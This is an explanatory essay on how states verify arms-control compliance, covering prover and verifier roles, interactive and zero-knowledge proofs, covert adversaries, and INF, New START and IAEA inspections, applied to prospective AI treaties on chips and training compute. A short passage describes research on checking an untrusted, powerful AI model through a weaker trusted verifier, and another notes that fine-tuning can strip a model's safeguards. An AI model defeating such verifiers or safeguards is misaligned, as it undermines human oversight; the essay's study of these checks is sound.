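# Prover and verifier: how states demonstrate compliance with arms control, and how the roles carry over to AI agreements

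## Background: what verification is for, and what an AI agreement would limit

Verification in arms control means finding out whether the parties to an agreement keep it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study of how states could check agreements on artificial intelligence, defines the prover as a state that claims to be trying to show that it complies. The verifier is the institution that assesses the claim, such as another state or an international body. This definition of the prover includes a state that appears to cooperate while it cheats, so the verifier has to reach a judgement without knowing at the outset whether the prover is honest.

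The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from computer science, and AI researchers often apply them to parties other than states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the prover can be a private company or a government. A 2026 conference paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, uses the terms for the operator of a computing cluster and the party that audits it. Under a treaty, the state must prove compliance to other states even if a company owns every machine, so a government would need the cooperation of its companies before it could do so.

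Many agreements make each state both prover and verifier, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles. This restrains what states ask for, because a government that wants inspectors to roam freely through its rival's bases must usually open its own on the same terms.

### From rule to response

Verification schemes use very different methods, but all follow much the same steps. The parties agree on a rule, and each declares what it has and does that the rule covers. The verifier collects evidence, analyses it and reaches a finding. The parties then respond, even if only by carrying on as before.

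*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the London centre VERTIC, gives the example of a state with 35,000 troops that agrees to cut them by ten per cent a year for five years. Its opening declaration is 35,000, and after a year it should be able to declare 31,500. The verifier might count the soldiers at a few bases, compare the totals with satellite pictures of others, and ask about a battalion that the declaration omits. A good explanation settles the matter until the next year's figures arrive, but a bad one may lead to a closer inspection and eventually to a finding that the state has broken the agreement.

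UNIDIR uses "verification" to mean gathering information, analysing it and judging compliance. "Monitoring" is the gathering alone. Enforcement comes afterwards and is often someone else's job. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, reports apparent violations chiefly to the UN Security Council and leaves penalties to states. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for AI, but some of the hardware they discuss would combine verification and enforcement. A chip that blocks forbidden jobs, for example, has to check each job against the rule before enforcing it. The researchers advise caution with such devices and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

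States also use confidence-building measures to reduce suspicion. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, exchange information about their activities. Such exchanges can be useful with or without a verification regime, but Harack and colleagues point out that they are not intended to be verified.

### What verification does for the parties

According to the UNIDIR handbook, verification serves to detect violations, deter them, and let compliant states show that they are complying. Harack and colleagues adopt these three purposes for AI.

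The handbook's test is whether the system has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation while the other parties can still respond. Deterrence requires less, because a government thinking of cheating cannot be sure what the verifier will find, or when. Several independent sources of information make the risk harder to judge. A system that misses some violations can therefore still prevent many, although it will do little to deter a government that does not mind being caught.

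Verification also gives an honest state a way to show that it is complying, which is why a state would volunteer for the role of prover. Without an accepted procedure, an honest government can only claim to be honest, and a dishonest one can make the same claim. But UNIDIR warns that a cheating state may use the procedure to be found compliant.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how restraint can fail when neither side can check the other. Suppose two states can each hold back from building a weapon or race to build it. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state gets more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, even though each would get 3 if both held back.

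Repeated play can make the bargain hold, provided that cheating is detected. Let δ be the probability that the two states will face the same choice again, and suppose each holds back until it discovers that the other has cheated, then races permanently. If discovery takes *k* rounds, the cheat collects 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later one. Complying does at least as well as cheating when δ^*k* ≥ 1/3. If discovery takes one round, δ must be at least one third; if it takes five, δ must be at least about 0.80. If cheating is never discovered, no value of δ is high enough. The speed of detection therefore matters as well as its certainty. Punishment matters too, because a verifier's findings don't change either state's payoffs unless they have consequences.

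States insist on more verification when a hidden violation could do them more harm. They spent decades working on verification before they agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Harack and colleagues expect states to demand strong verification for AI because it could be strategically valuable.

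### With and without the other side's help

A verifier can gather evidence unilaterally, without help from the state under scrutiny, or it can ask that state for access. Unilateral verification relies mainly on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, aircraft, remote sensors and listening stations. Negotiators have usually avoided defining the term, and UNIDIR notes that it is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services can learn. Some treaties between Washington and Moscow nevertheless forbade either side to interfere with the other's national technical means.

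Cooperative verification requires the prover to take part by exchanging data, admitting inspectors, or letting the verifier install cameras and seals. This gives the verifier access to things that satellites cannot detect and gives the prover some influence over how the checking happens.

The naval agreements of the early twentieth century could do without such access. In the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, signed at Washington in February 1922, five powers capped their battle fleets at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The parties also promised to declare to one another when they laid the keel of a replacement ship, along with its dimensions and displacement. According to Harack and colleagues, cooperative checking seemed unnecessary because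 governments considered it infeasible to hide a naval build-up.

A large AI data centre is also hard to hide from the air. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the practical limit of satellite detection at around 10 megawatts, the power draw of roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, an AI chip that researchers use as a standard unit of computing power. Facilities above that limit can be recognised by their cooling equipment, which is unusual on buildings of that size. In the sample the paper cites, an automated classifier of satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all of those below. A cluster of 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. These figures rest on one open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities.

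The comparison with battleships is limited because a photograph of a warship goes a long way towards showing what the ship is for, while a photograph of a data centre does not reveal what its chips are calculating. An agreement on AI would mostly concern those calculations. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can use unilateral methods to see the broad shape of another state's AI activity and to help catch undeclared sites, but that they will need cooperation to check rules on computation.

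### The AI that a verifier would have to deal with

The models at issue consist of a program and a very large set of numbers, called model weights. Developers train a model by running the program on enormous quantities of text, images or other data and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller scale, that adapts a trained model to a particular task. It can also remove a model's safeguards. Inference means running the model, for example to answer a user's question.

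All this calculation runs on chips. For the largest models, these are specialised chips that companies install in data centres. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most advanced development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. Fine-tuning a model whose weights are public, by contrast, may cost only thousands of dollars on hardware that a consumer can buy. Developers guard weights closely because anyone with access to them can easily copy them and run the model on suitable machines.

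An agreement could in principle regulate any of the ingredients of AI. Most verification proposals concentrate on chips because they are physical objects that inspectors can count and that, unlike data or algorithms, cannot be copied digitally. Electricity use also leaves physical traces, but electricity has so many other uses that accounting for it would mean intruding on much of the economy. Whistleblowers and interviews can provide information with little new technology. But witnesses can lie or stay loyal, and Harack and colleagues would not have an agreement rely on them alone.

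A few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain, so a verifier could follow new chips from a handful of factories to the buildings where they end up. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites.

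There are two serious objections to limiting AI by counting chips. One is that it is unclear which chips should count. The best consumer graphics processors come close to specialised AI chips, so exempting them would leave a gap, while including them would extend the regime into private homes. The other is that better algorithms get more out of the same chips every year, so an amount of compute that looks safely small when states sign an agreement may later be enough for something dangerous. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit is likely to hold indefinitely, and see verification as a way to keep the most advanced systems under observation while societies prepare defences. On that view, counting chips gives societies more time to prepare, and how much more depends on how fast algorithms improve.

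### What states might promise

Researchers have drafted many possible rules for AI. Four kinds of obligation recur, and they make quite different demands on a verifier.

A cap on training compute is the closest equivalent to a tonnage limit. It bars every state from training a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Of the four proposals with a figure that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one sets the cap at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. An H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so a thousand of them would reach the lowest cap in about a month, and a hundred thousand would take more than nine months to reach the highest. Three of the proposals add a lower threshold at which licensing or monitoring begins. Under the strictest, monitoring starts at 10^22 operations for training runs and at 16 H100s for hardware clusters.

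A duty to declare large training runs would not by itself restrict them. States would report which models they had trained, how much compute each took, and possibly how the models performed in tests. The difficulty is checking that the declaration is complete, because a verifier may be able to confirm every run on the list and still have no assurance that the prover listed them all.

Tests before deployment assess the trained model rather than the amount of computation used to produce it. In an example from Baker and colleagues, states would measure how much easier a new model makes it to obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it and test again before releasing the model widely. The verifier must confirm that the model tested is the one deployed. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of such tests is still immature, so even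 an authentic result may not establish how dangerous the model is.

Limits on use would apply after a model exists. States might agree, for instance, to restrict large models specialised for military purposes. A verifier could partly check compliance by looking for weapons data in the training material. But small models may be enough for many military tasks, and a regime built around large clusters could miss them. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They expected verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then.

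## Prover and verifier in the theory of proof, and what changes when they are states

Computer scientists defined the roles of prover and verifier to study what a weak party can learn from a strong one that it does not trust. For some procedures, they can calculate the probability that the verifier will accept a false claim, and make it as small as they like. Such a guarantee would be useful to a treaty verifier, but it depends on assumptions, several of which do not hold between states.

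### Proof by questioning

A traditional mathematical proof is a text that a reader can check alone. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) compares it to a proof written in a book, and compares an interactive proof to one that a lecturer explains in class. The lecturer only has to answer the questions that people ask, whereas the writer of the book has to answer every possible question in advance.

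In an interactive proof, as they defined it, the prover and verifier are programs that receive the same input, and the prover claims this input has some property. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier must finish in polynomial time, so its work can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, which in practice means the work is feasible. The two exchange messages until the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier can also toss coins the prover does not see.

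The verifier's coin tosses are essential. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson point out in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991) that a verifier that never acts at random can learn nothing from the conversation that a written proof could not have shown. A prover able to predict every question could write out the answers beforehand. They also note that the prover's advantage may be extra information about the input instead of greater computing power. That is closer to the position of a state, which knows what its own laboratories are doing.

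AI safety researchers use the same scheme to supervise AI systems. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) make the prover a powerful, untrusted AI model and the verifier a weaker, trusted one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) adapts the theory so that an honest prover needs only a feasible amount of computation, while a dishonest one with unlimited computing power still cannot fool the verifier. Neither paper addresses relations between governments.

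### Completeness of a proof system, soundness and zero knowledge

An interactive proof has to meet two conditions, and each allows some probability of error. Completeness means that if the claim is true and the prover follows the procedure, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − α. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most β, whatever the prover does. Hammond and Adam-Day require α + β to be less than 1. Otherwise a verifier that ignored the prover and accepted three claims in ten at random would qualify, with α = 0.7 and β = 0.3. The original definition is much stricter, requiring both error probabilities to be negligible for long inputs.

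These probabilities come only from the verifier's own coin tosses, so the verifier needs no opinion about the prover's honesty or abilities. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that the verifier need only trust its own coins. β, the probability of accepting a claim that is false, is easily confused with the probability that an accepted claim is false. The second probability also depends on how likely the prover was to cheat.

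The verifier learns less from a rejection than from an acceptance. A prover with a true claim can still answer badly or refuse to answer, so a rejection shows only that the prover failed to prove its claim.

Some interactive proofs are also zero-knowledge, which protects the prover's secrets. The verifier can work out nothing after such a proof that it couldn't have worked out about as easily by itself, given only that the claim is true. Formally, for every strategy the verifier might use, including dishonest ones, there must be an efficient program, called a simulator, that imitates the conversation without any contact with the prover. Its imitations must be practically indistinguishable from real conversations. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. There would be no point in calling if the reporter could type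 out the same conversations at home, with the same probabilities.

### Proving that two graphs are different

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs with numbered points are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one produces the other. A hexagon and a graph made of two separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point. They are not isomorphic, because the hexagon is in one piece and renumbering cannot join the triangles.

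To show that two graphs are the same, a prover can simply state the renumbering. To show that they are different, it has to rule out every renumbering, and 20 points allow about 2.4 × 10^18 of them. Goldreich and colleagues replace this search with a series of questions. Call the graphs A and B. Each round goes as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. It renumbers the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
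3. The prover answers "A" or "B".
4. If the answer is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim. If it is right, they go on to the next round.

When the graphs are different, the scrambled graph matches only one of them. A prover with unlimited computing power can find out which, so it always answers correctly and α is zero. With the hexagon and the triangles, it only has to check whether the scrambled graph is in one piece.

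Now suppose the claim is false and both graphs are chains of three points, with point 2 in the middle of A and point 3 in the middle of B. Random renumbering is equally likely to put 1, 2 or 3 in the middle, whichever graph the verifier chose. If the prover receives a chain with 1 in the middle, it is equally likely to have come from A or B. The same is true of isomorphic graphs of any size. Computing power does not help, because the scrambled graph contains no information about which graph the verifier chose. A cheating prover therefore guesses right with probability 1/2 in each round and passes all *k* rounds with probability 1/2^*k*, which is about one in a thousand for 10 rounds and one in a million for 20.

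Here the prover has shown that no matching renumbering exists, which is a negative claim. The main example in the 1985 paper was also a negative claim, that a given number has no square root in the arithmetic of remainders. Such proofs are possible because both parties have the whole object the claim is about. Any renumbering that could refute the claim is a renumbering of graphs the verifier already has. A state that claims to have no secret data centre cannot hand over its whole territory in the same way.

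An honest verifier learns nothing else from the answers, since it already knows what each one should be. But a dishonest verifier could send a third graph and learn whether it matches A or B. Goldreich and colleagues prevent this by making the verifier show that its question came from A or B, without showing which. The verifier sends the question with many pairs of graphs, each containing a scrambled A and a scrambled B in random order. The prover picks some pairs at random, and the verifier reveals how it made them. For each remaining pair, the verifier shows that the question matches one of the two graphs. The prover answers only after these checks.

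### Records in place of the object

In arms control, the claim is usually about weapons, buildings or machines that the prover controls, but the verifier may receive only a declaration or a set of records. Even a flawless proof about those records establishes only what they contain. A state might prove that the log of a training run stays below a compute cap even though the state's chips did something else or the log came from another cluster.

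The verifier must therefore first use evidence from outside the proof to establish that the records describe the real machines. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a study of whether electricity use can expose undeclared computation, has to assume that nobody can forge the meter readings and that the declared work really ran.

Hash commitments narrow this gap for digital records. If a device on the chip or the network computes them as the data pass through, the prover cannot later substitute different data. Both sides can then refer to the same data, even though only the prover can read them. Harack and colleagues base their two main proposals for data centres on this method. But inspectors still have to examine the device, make sure no data can bypass it, and monitor it afterwards.

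Zero knowledge is harder to apply to physical objects than to digital data, and Fisch, Freund and Naor observe in *Physical zero-knowledge proofs of physical properties* that it is less well developed for them. However, Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) have worked on adapting the idea to nuclear warheads.

A better proof about the records cannot make up for a weak link between the records and the machines. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating prover will attack whichever part of the verification is least likely to catch it. If inspectors would miss a falsified link 5 per cent of the time, a cheat has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, whether the proof about the records takes 20 rounds or 200.

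### A verifier with interests of its own

The theory assumes that the verifier wants to know whether the claim is true and has no reason to deceive itself. Zero knowledge protects the prover from improper questions, but the definitions don't prevent a verifier from announcing that it has rejected a valid proof. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), most research on checking the outputs of AI models either uses the checks to train a model or assumes that the checker judges correctly.

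A state may misreport its findings to others. A government that wants to leave an agreement may gain by announcing a violation that never happened, and one that wants to protect a wider settlement may not report a real violation. Third parties will want to examine the evidence for themselves, but the transcript of an interactive proof may prove nothing to them. If a verifier publishes 20 correct answers from the graph proof, an outsider cannot tell whether the prover worked them out or the verifier told the prover the coin tosses.

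Zero knowledge makes this problem worse, because the simulator that guarantees secrecy can also forge transcripts. The verifier is convinced only because it knows it chose its questions at random and kept them secret. An honest prover that faces a false accusation has the same problem, since its copy of the transcript proves nothing to anyone else.

Drawing the questions in public would help. In a variant of the interactive proof by the mathematician László Babai, the prover sees the verifier's coin tosses. Goldreich and colleagues cite a result that this variant can prove the same claims, although it needs different procedures. For example, the graph proof above would be useless if the prover could see the coin. States could fix their records and then hold a lottery in front of all parties to choose which records to examine. Anyone who trusted the lottery could check the answers. But the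 answers may contain the information that the prover wants to keep from most of the people watching.

### Inspections as rounds

Each round of the graph proof takes only two messages, whereas an inspection costs money, interrupts work and gives foreign officials another look at a sensitive site. A state will therefore not agree to enough inspections to reduce the chance of error to one in a million.

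The results of inspections are also correlated. In the graph proof, the verifier tosses a new coin each round, so a lucky guess does not help the prover in the next one. But a method that hides equipment from inspectors in March will probably still work in June. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a cheating state has found a method these inspections can never detect, and that otherwise each inspection catches it half the time. Its chance of surviving *k* inspections is then 0.1 + 0.9/2^*k*. After 20 inspections this is still about 10 per cent, and more inspections of the same kind will not bring it below that, though a different kind of evidence might.

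Repeating inspections also makes false alarms more likely. The honest prover in the graph proof never makes a mistake, so it can safely repeat any number of rounds. But a compliant state can fail an inspection because an instrument breaks or an official loses paperwork. If it has an independent 2 per cent chance of such a failure at each inspection, it has a 33 per cent chance of failing at least one of 20 inspections. A verifier that treated every failure as proof of cheating would soon accuse honest states, but forgiving failures freely would sacrifice some soundness.

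The closest match to the mathematical case is random sampling from a long list of digital records. Harack and colleagues consider a state that hides a forbidden training run by splitting it into a thousand small workloads. They argue that testing a random selection of workloads would be enough to expose a major violation. The table gives the chance of finding at least one forbidden workload if the verifier selects each workload independently and recognises every forbidden one it tests.

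| Share of workloads tested | 10 forbidden workloads | 100 forbidden workloads | 1,000 forbidden workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Testing one workload in a hundred will almost certainly expose the large violation but will probably miss the smallest. Treaty violations vary in size, whereas the claim in the graph proof is either true or false, and a false claim has the same chance of being caught in every round. Baker and colleagues add that methods based on sampling and approximation may be unable to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. The figures in the table also assume that the list includes every workload, but a cheating state would have good reason to leave some out.

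### A prover that is afraid of being caught

Soundness has to hold against every possible prover, including one willing to fail a million times to succeed once. The theory attaches no penalty to a failed attempt. But a state caught cheating may lose its reputation and the benefits of the agreement, and may face sanctions or a renewed arms race, so a much smaller chance of detection than soundness requires could be enough to deter it.

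Cryptographers model such behaviour with the covert adversary, which is willing to break any rule but does not want to be caught. Aumann and Lindell first presented the idea in 2007 and developed it in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010). Their subject is secure computation, in which parties who distrust one another calculate a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their private inputs. Researchers had usually assumed that an opponent was either semi-honest or malicious. A semi-honest opponent follows the procedure but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. A malicious one may do anything, and protecting against it takes a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell thought that the covert adversary described behaviour in many business, political and diplomatic settings.

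They measure protection by the deterrence factor ε, a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1. If a strategy would let the adversary cheat successfully with probability *p*, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × *p*. With ε = 1/2, for example, a strategy that would succeed 80 per cent of the time carries at least a 40 per cent risk of exposure. Cheating can still succeed under this definition. Every adversary faces the same risk of exposure and decides whether to accept it, so the definition does not assume that the adversary is timid.

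One of their procedures shows how a verifier can create that risk. One party prepares several encrypted copies of a calculation, and the other opens all but one, chosen at random, to check them. If one of ten copies is false, the cheat escapes only if that copy is the one left closed, a one in ten chance. The full procedure has another source of error, so three copies with modest additional safeguards give ε = 1/2, and ten copies with stronger safeguards give about 0.9. Users can therefore choose how much extra work to do for more deterrence.

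How much they need depends on what happens to a cheat who is caught. In one version of the definition, a cheat learns the other parties' secrets even when caught. In the strongest version, a cheat who is caught gets nothing. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker version to letting bank robbers keep the money after they are arrested. An AI agreement could easily have this weakness, because a state caught training a forbidden model may still have the model.

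The probability of detection needed to deter a violation depends on whether a state that is caught keeps what it gained. Let *G* be the value of the violation to the state, *L* the penalty for being caught, and *d* the probability of detection. If detection deprives the state of its gain, the state expects to lose by cheating when *d* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). A penalty four times as large as the gain then deters cheating at any detection probability above 20 per cent. If the state keeps its gain, *d* must be greater than *G*/*L*. The same penalty then requires a detection probability above 25 per cent, and a penalty no larger than the gain will not deter the state even if detection is certain.

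Harack and colleagues model a state under an AI agreement as a covert adversary. They want verification to work even when governments look for ways around the checks while trying to demonstrate compliance. This model seems reasonable. It would be naive to plan for a semi-honest state, which would never tamper with a meter, and a state that did not care about exposure would have little reason to cooperate with inspectors. It also fits the standard governments have applied in practice. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, who as US secretary of state defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles before it entered into force. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," Shultz said, but he maintained that the treaty's successive layers of procedures would be sufficient.

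However, Aumann and Lindell themselves warn that an adversary may decide that the benefits of cheating outweigh the risk. A state could decide this about an AI agreement, because the benefits of breaking it could look very large. The state could also reduce its chance of being caught, and Scher and Thiergart plan for states that might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification.

A covert adversary may also try to avoid detection by disputing access. If the random draw selects the one building that contains a violation, the state can refuse entry and cite national security. In an interactive proof, a prover that stops answering fails. An agreement needs an equivalent rule. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation.

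Deterrence also depends on whether others believe the accusation. In the original covert model, the honest party knows that the other has cheated but cannot prove it to outsiders. Kolesnikov and Malozemoff write in *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) that this prevents the use of such procedures in many practical settings. In *Calling out Cheaters* (2012), Asharov and Orlandi had already proposed a procedure that gives the honest party evidence of cheating which any third party can check. They argue that the threat of public humiliation or legal consequences makes even a small ε sufficient. If only a rival claims to have seen a state's violation, the penalty *L* may be small, and the smaller it is, the more often the verifier has to catch cheats to deter them.

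### Which guarantees carry over

Digital checks with the same structure as the graph proof also have soundness that can be quantified. The prover fixes its records with hash commitments, the verifier then selects some at random, and the prover has to account for exactly those. The guarantee is weaker than the mathematical one because a prover with unlimited computing power could find different data that fit the same hash commitment. Cryptographers call a procedure an "argument" instead of a "proof" when it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. A verifier that relies on an argument assumes that its rival cannot do calculations widely believed to be infeasible.

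Zero-knowledge proofs are possible in principle for a huge range of digital claims. Goldreich and colleagues showed that, if secure encryption exists, every claim with a short, easily checked written proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the researcher Yonadav Shavit judges such proofs too inefficient at the scale of AI training. Shavit proposes running the checks on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust.

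Mathematicians can prove that an honest prover in the graph example never fails, but states would have to measure completeness by running trials to find out how often meters, seals and inspection teams fail.

Soundness is only a metaphor when applied to an agreement as a whole. The claim that a state complies covers everything on its territory and perhaps beyond. No verification procedure examines most of that, so nobody can calculate β for the claim. A deterrence factor for the whole agreement is still useful as an estimate.

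## Who proves and who verifies in existing treaties

In the graph proof, one program asks the questions, checks the answers and decides whether to accept the claim. Treaties split that work into at least five jobs: receiving the prover's declarations, collecting evidence, analysing it, judging whether the state has complied, and responding if it has not. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (Podvig, 2019) treats the three tasks in its title as distinct even when only two states are involved. A state may therefore face several verifiers in turn, and the people who see the evidence may have no part in judging compliance.

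| Regime | Receives declarations | Collects and analyses evidence | Makes the finding | Responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russian missile treaties | The other state | The other state's inspectors, satellites and analysts | The other state | The other state |
| Nuclear safeguards | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | IAEA inspectors and analysts | IAEA Board of Governors | The Board, the UN Security Council, individual states |
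| Chemical Weapons Convention | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | OPCW inspectors and analysts | OPCW member states | OPCW members, the Security Council |
| Nuclear test ban | Few declarations required | Sensor stations run by host states; a data centre in Vienna | Each member for itself | Members, the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A UN office, which does not check them | No standing body | No standing body | The Security Council, individual states |

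### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union wanted to keep assembling a permitted missile, the SS-25, at a plant in Votkinsk that had also assembled the banned SS-20. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history, the two missiles had physically similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and rail cars. The missiles inside the canisters differed in the number of stages (two in the SS-20, three in the SS-25) and in the length of the second stage (2.87 metres in one, 3.07 metres in the other).

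The treaty let the United States station up to 30 inspectors at Votkinsk for up to 13 years. They could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but could not enter the plant. Rail cars big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile had to stop on the way out so that the inspectors could weigh and measure them and take an image of the missile in its canister. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also pick a missile and look at it with the canister open. The Soviet Union thus had to show what left the factory but could keep secret how it built missiles. The inspectors at Votkinsk could not detect an undeclared factory elsewhere, which the United States would have had to find by national technical means.

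The United States assembled no missile that resembled a banned one, so it had no equivalent plant to offer. Under the treaty, Soviet inspectors instead went to a former production site in Magna, Utah, which had stopped making motors for the Pershing II missile in June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect. They probably expected to learn little there, but their presence mattered because it meant that each government both inspected and was inspected. *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* records that almost every right in the treaty was reciprocal, so arrangements at one plant affected arrangements at the other.

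Each government analysed its own inspectors' reports and reached its own findings. The inspection rights expired in 2001, but the treaty lasted until 2 August 2019, when it ended after a formal American withdrawal (NTI, *INF Treaty*). The two sides therefore had no on-site inspectors during their final dispute, over the Russian 9M729 missile.

### One inspection under New START

New START, in force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, counting those on long-range missiles plus one for every heavy bomber. Twice a year each state declared its totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. It also notified the other when missiles moved or changed status. By the spring of 2012 the two had exchanged over 2,300 of these notifications, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.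 Every missile carried a permanent identifier, so the other side could track it in the data.

Inspectors then checked samples of what the other state had declared. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and in 2011 both made all 18. Ten could go to bases with deployed weapons (Type One) and eight to places that held only non-deployed ones (Type Two). A Type One inspection of a missile base followed these steps, most of them set out in the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*:

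1. The inspecting state announces its team at least 32 hours before it lands, without saying which base it will visit.
2. At the airport, the host's escorts examine the team's equipment, such as measuring tapes, torches, seals and radiation detectors. They can impound any item that they think could serve another purpose.
3. Within four hours of landing, the team leader names the base. The host must stop missiles from leaving it, and has 24 hours to get the team there. The escorts decide how the inspectors travel.
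4. At the base, the host states how many warheads are on each deployed missile. The inspectors then choose one missile.
5. The host opens the front of that missile, and the inspectors count the warheads. The host may cover them to hide their design.
6. The inspectors read the identifiers on the chosen missile and on any non-deployed missiles at the base.
7. If something is unclear, the inspectors can ask for a photograph. The two sides agree on the angle, an escort takes the picture, and both sign the print for the inspection report.

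Step 4 works like a check with hash commitments, because the host must state every figure before it knows which missile the inspectors will open. If the host has put extra warheads on one missile in twenty and the inspectors open ten missiles a year at random, they have a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one false figure within a year, and about 92 per cent within five years if the cheating continues. These odds may be enough to deter cheating. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, told the Senate that the inspections would help to discourage it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* quotes his testimony that each side would have "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies" between reports and reality.

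During an inspection, the host also had the right to use a neutron detector to prove that an object on the front of a missile was not a warhead, even though it looked like one. The host had to use the visitors' detector unless both governments agreed that it could use its own. Before the host could use its own, the verifier had to receive a sample of the model to buy or examine, along with an explanation of how it worked. The verifier could then partly dismantle the detectors meant for inspections and seal their cases.

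The annex includes similar safeguards for satellite navigation receivers, which the host supplied to confirm the position of a missile silo. Before the journey, the two sides tested the receivers at two places with known coordinates, one chosen by an escort and the other by an inspector. The inspectors then sealed the receivers, and the escorts carried them. A reading counted as correct if it was off by no more than 12 seconds of latitude, or about 370 metres.

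Inspectors recorded in their report what had happened and what remained in dispute, but they did not judge whether the host had complied. Unresolved questions went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments met and neither could outvote the other. The State Department judged Russian compliance for the United States, with no review by an outside body, and had to tell the Senate each year whether it could certify that compliance.

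The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* says that Washington and Moscow collect most of the information they need by national technical means, such as satellites, and use data exchanges and inspections to supplement and confirm it. Satellites cannot establish warhead numbers on their own. Treaties before New START avoided this problem by assigning each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Under those rules, the United States was counted as having over 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, although, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes, the Pentagon put the actual number below 2,200.

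Without the prover's help after 2022, the verifier could still use satellites and other intelligence to exclude a large violation of New START, but not a small one. Russia refused inspections, and on 28 February 2023 it declared the treaty suspended and stopped sending data, while promising to stay within the limits. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024, but could not rule out that it had exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The report adds that even full inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number of warheads.

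The United States also stopped sending its own data, calling this a lawful countermeasure. Because the exchange was reciprocal, Russia's penalty for withholding information about its own forces was losing information about American forces. The Russian government was evidently willing to accept this loss.

### An agency with inspectors: nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all but five member states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The proof starts with the companies and institutes that run reactors and fuel plants. They keep accounts of their nuclear material for a national authority, which reports to the IAEA what material the state has and how it moves. The state also gives the IAEA the design of each facility so that the agency can decide where to measure and where to put cameras and seals. For a new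 facility, the state must do this before any nuclear material goes in.

Inspectors compare the accounts with the material itself. For each accounting area and period, they calculate:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock*

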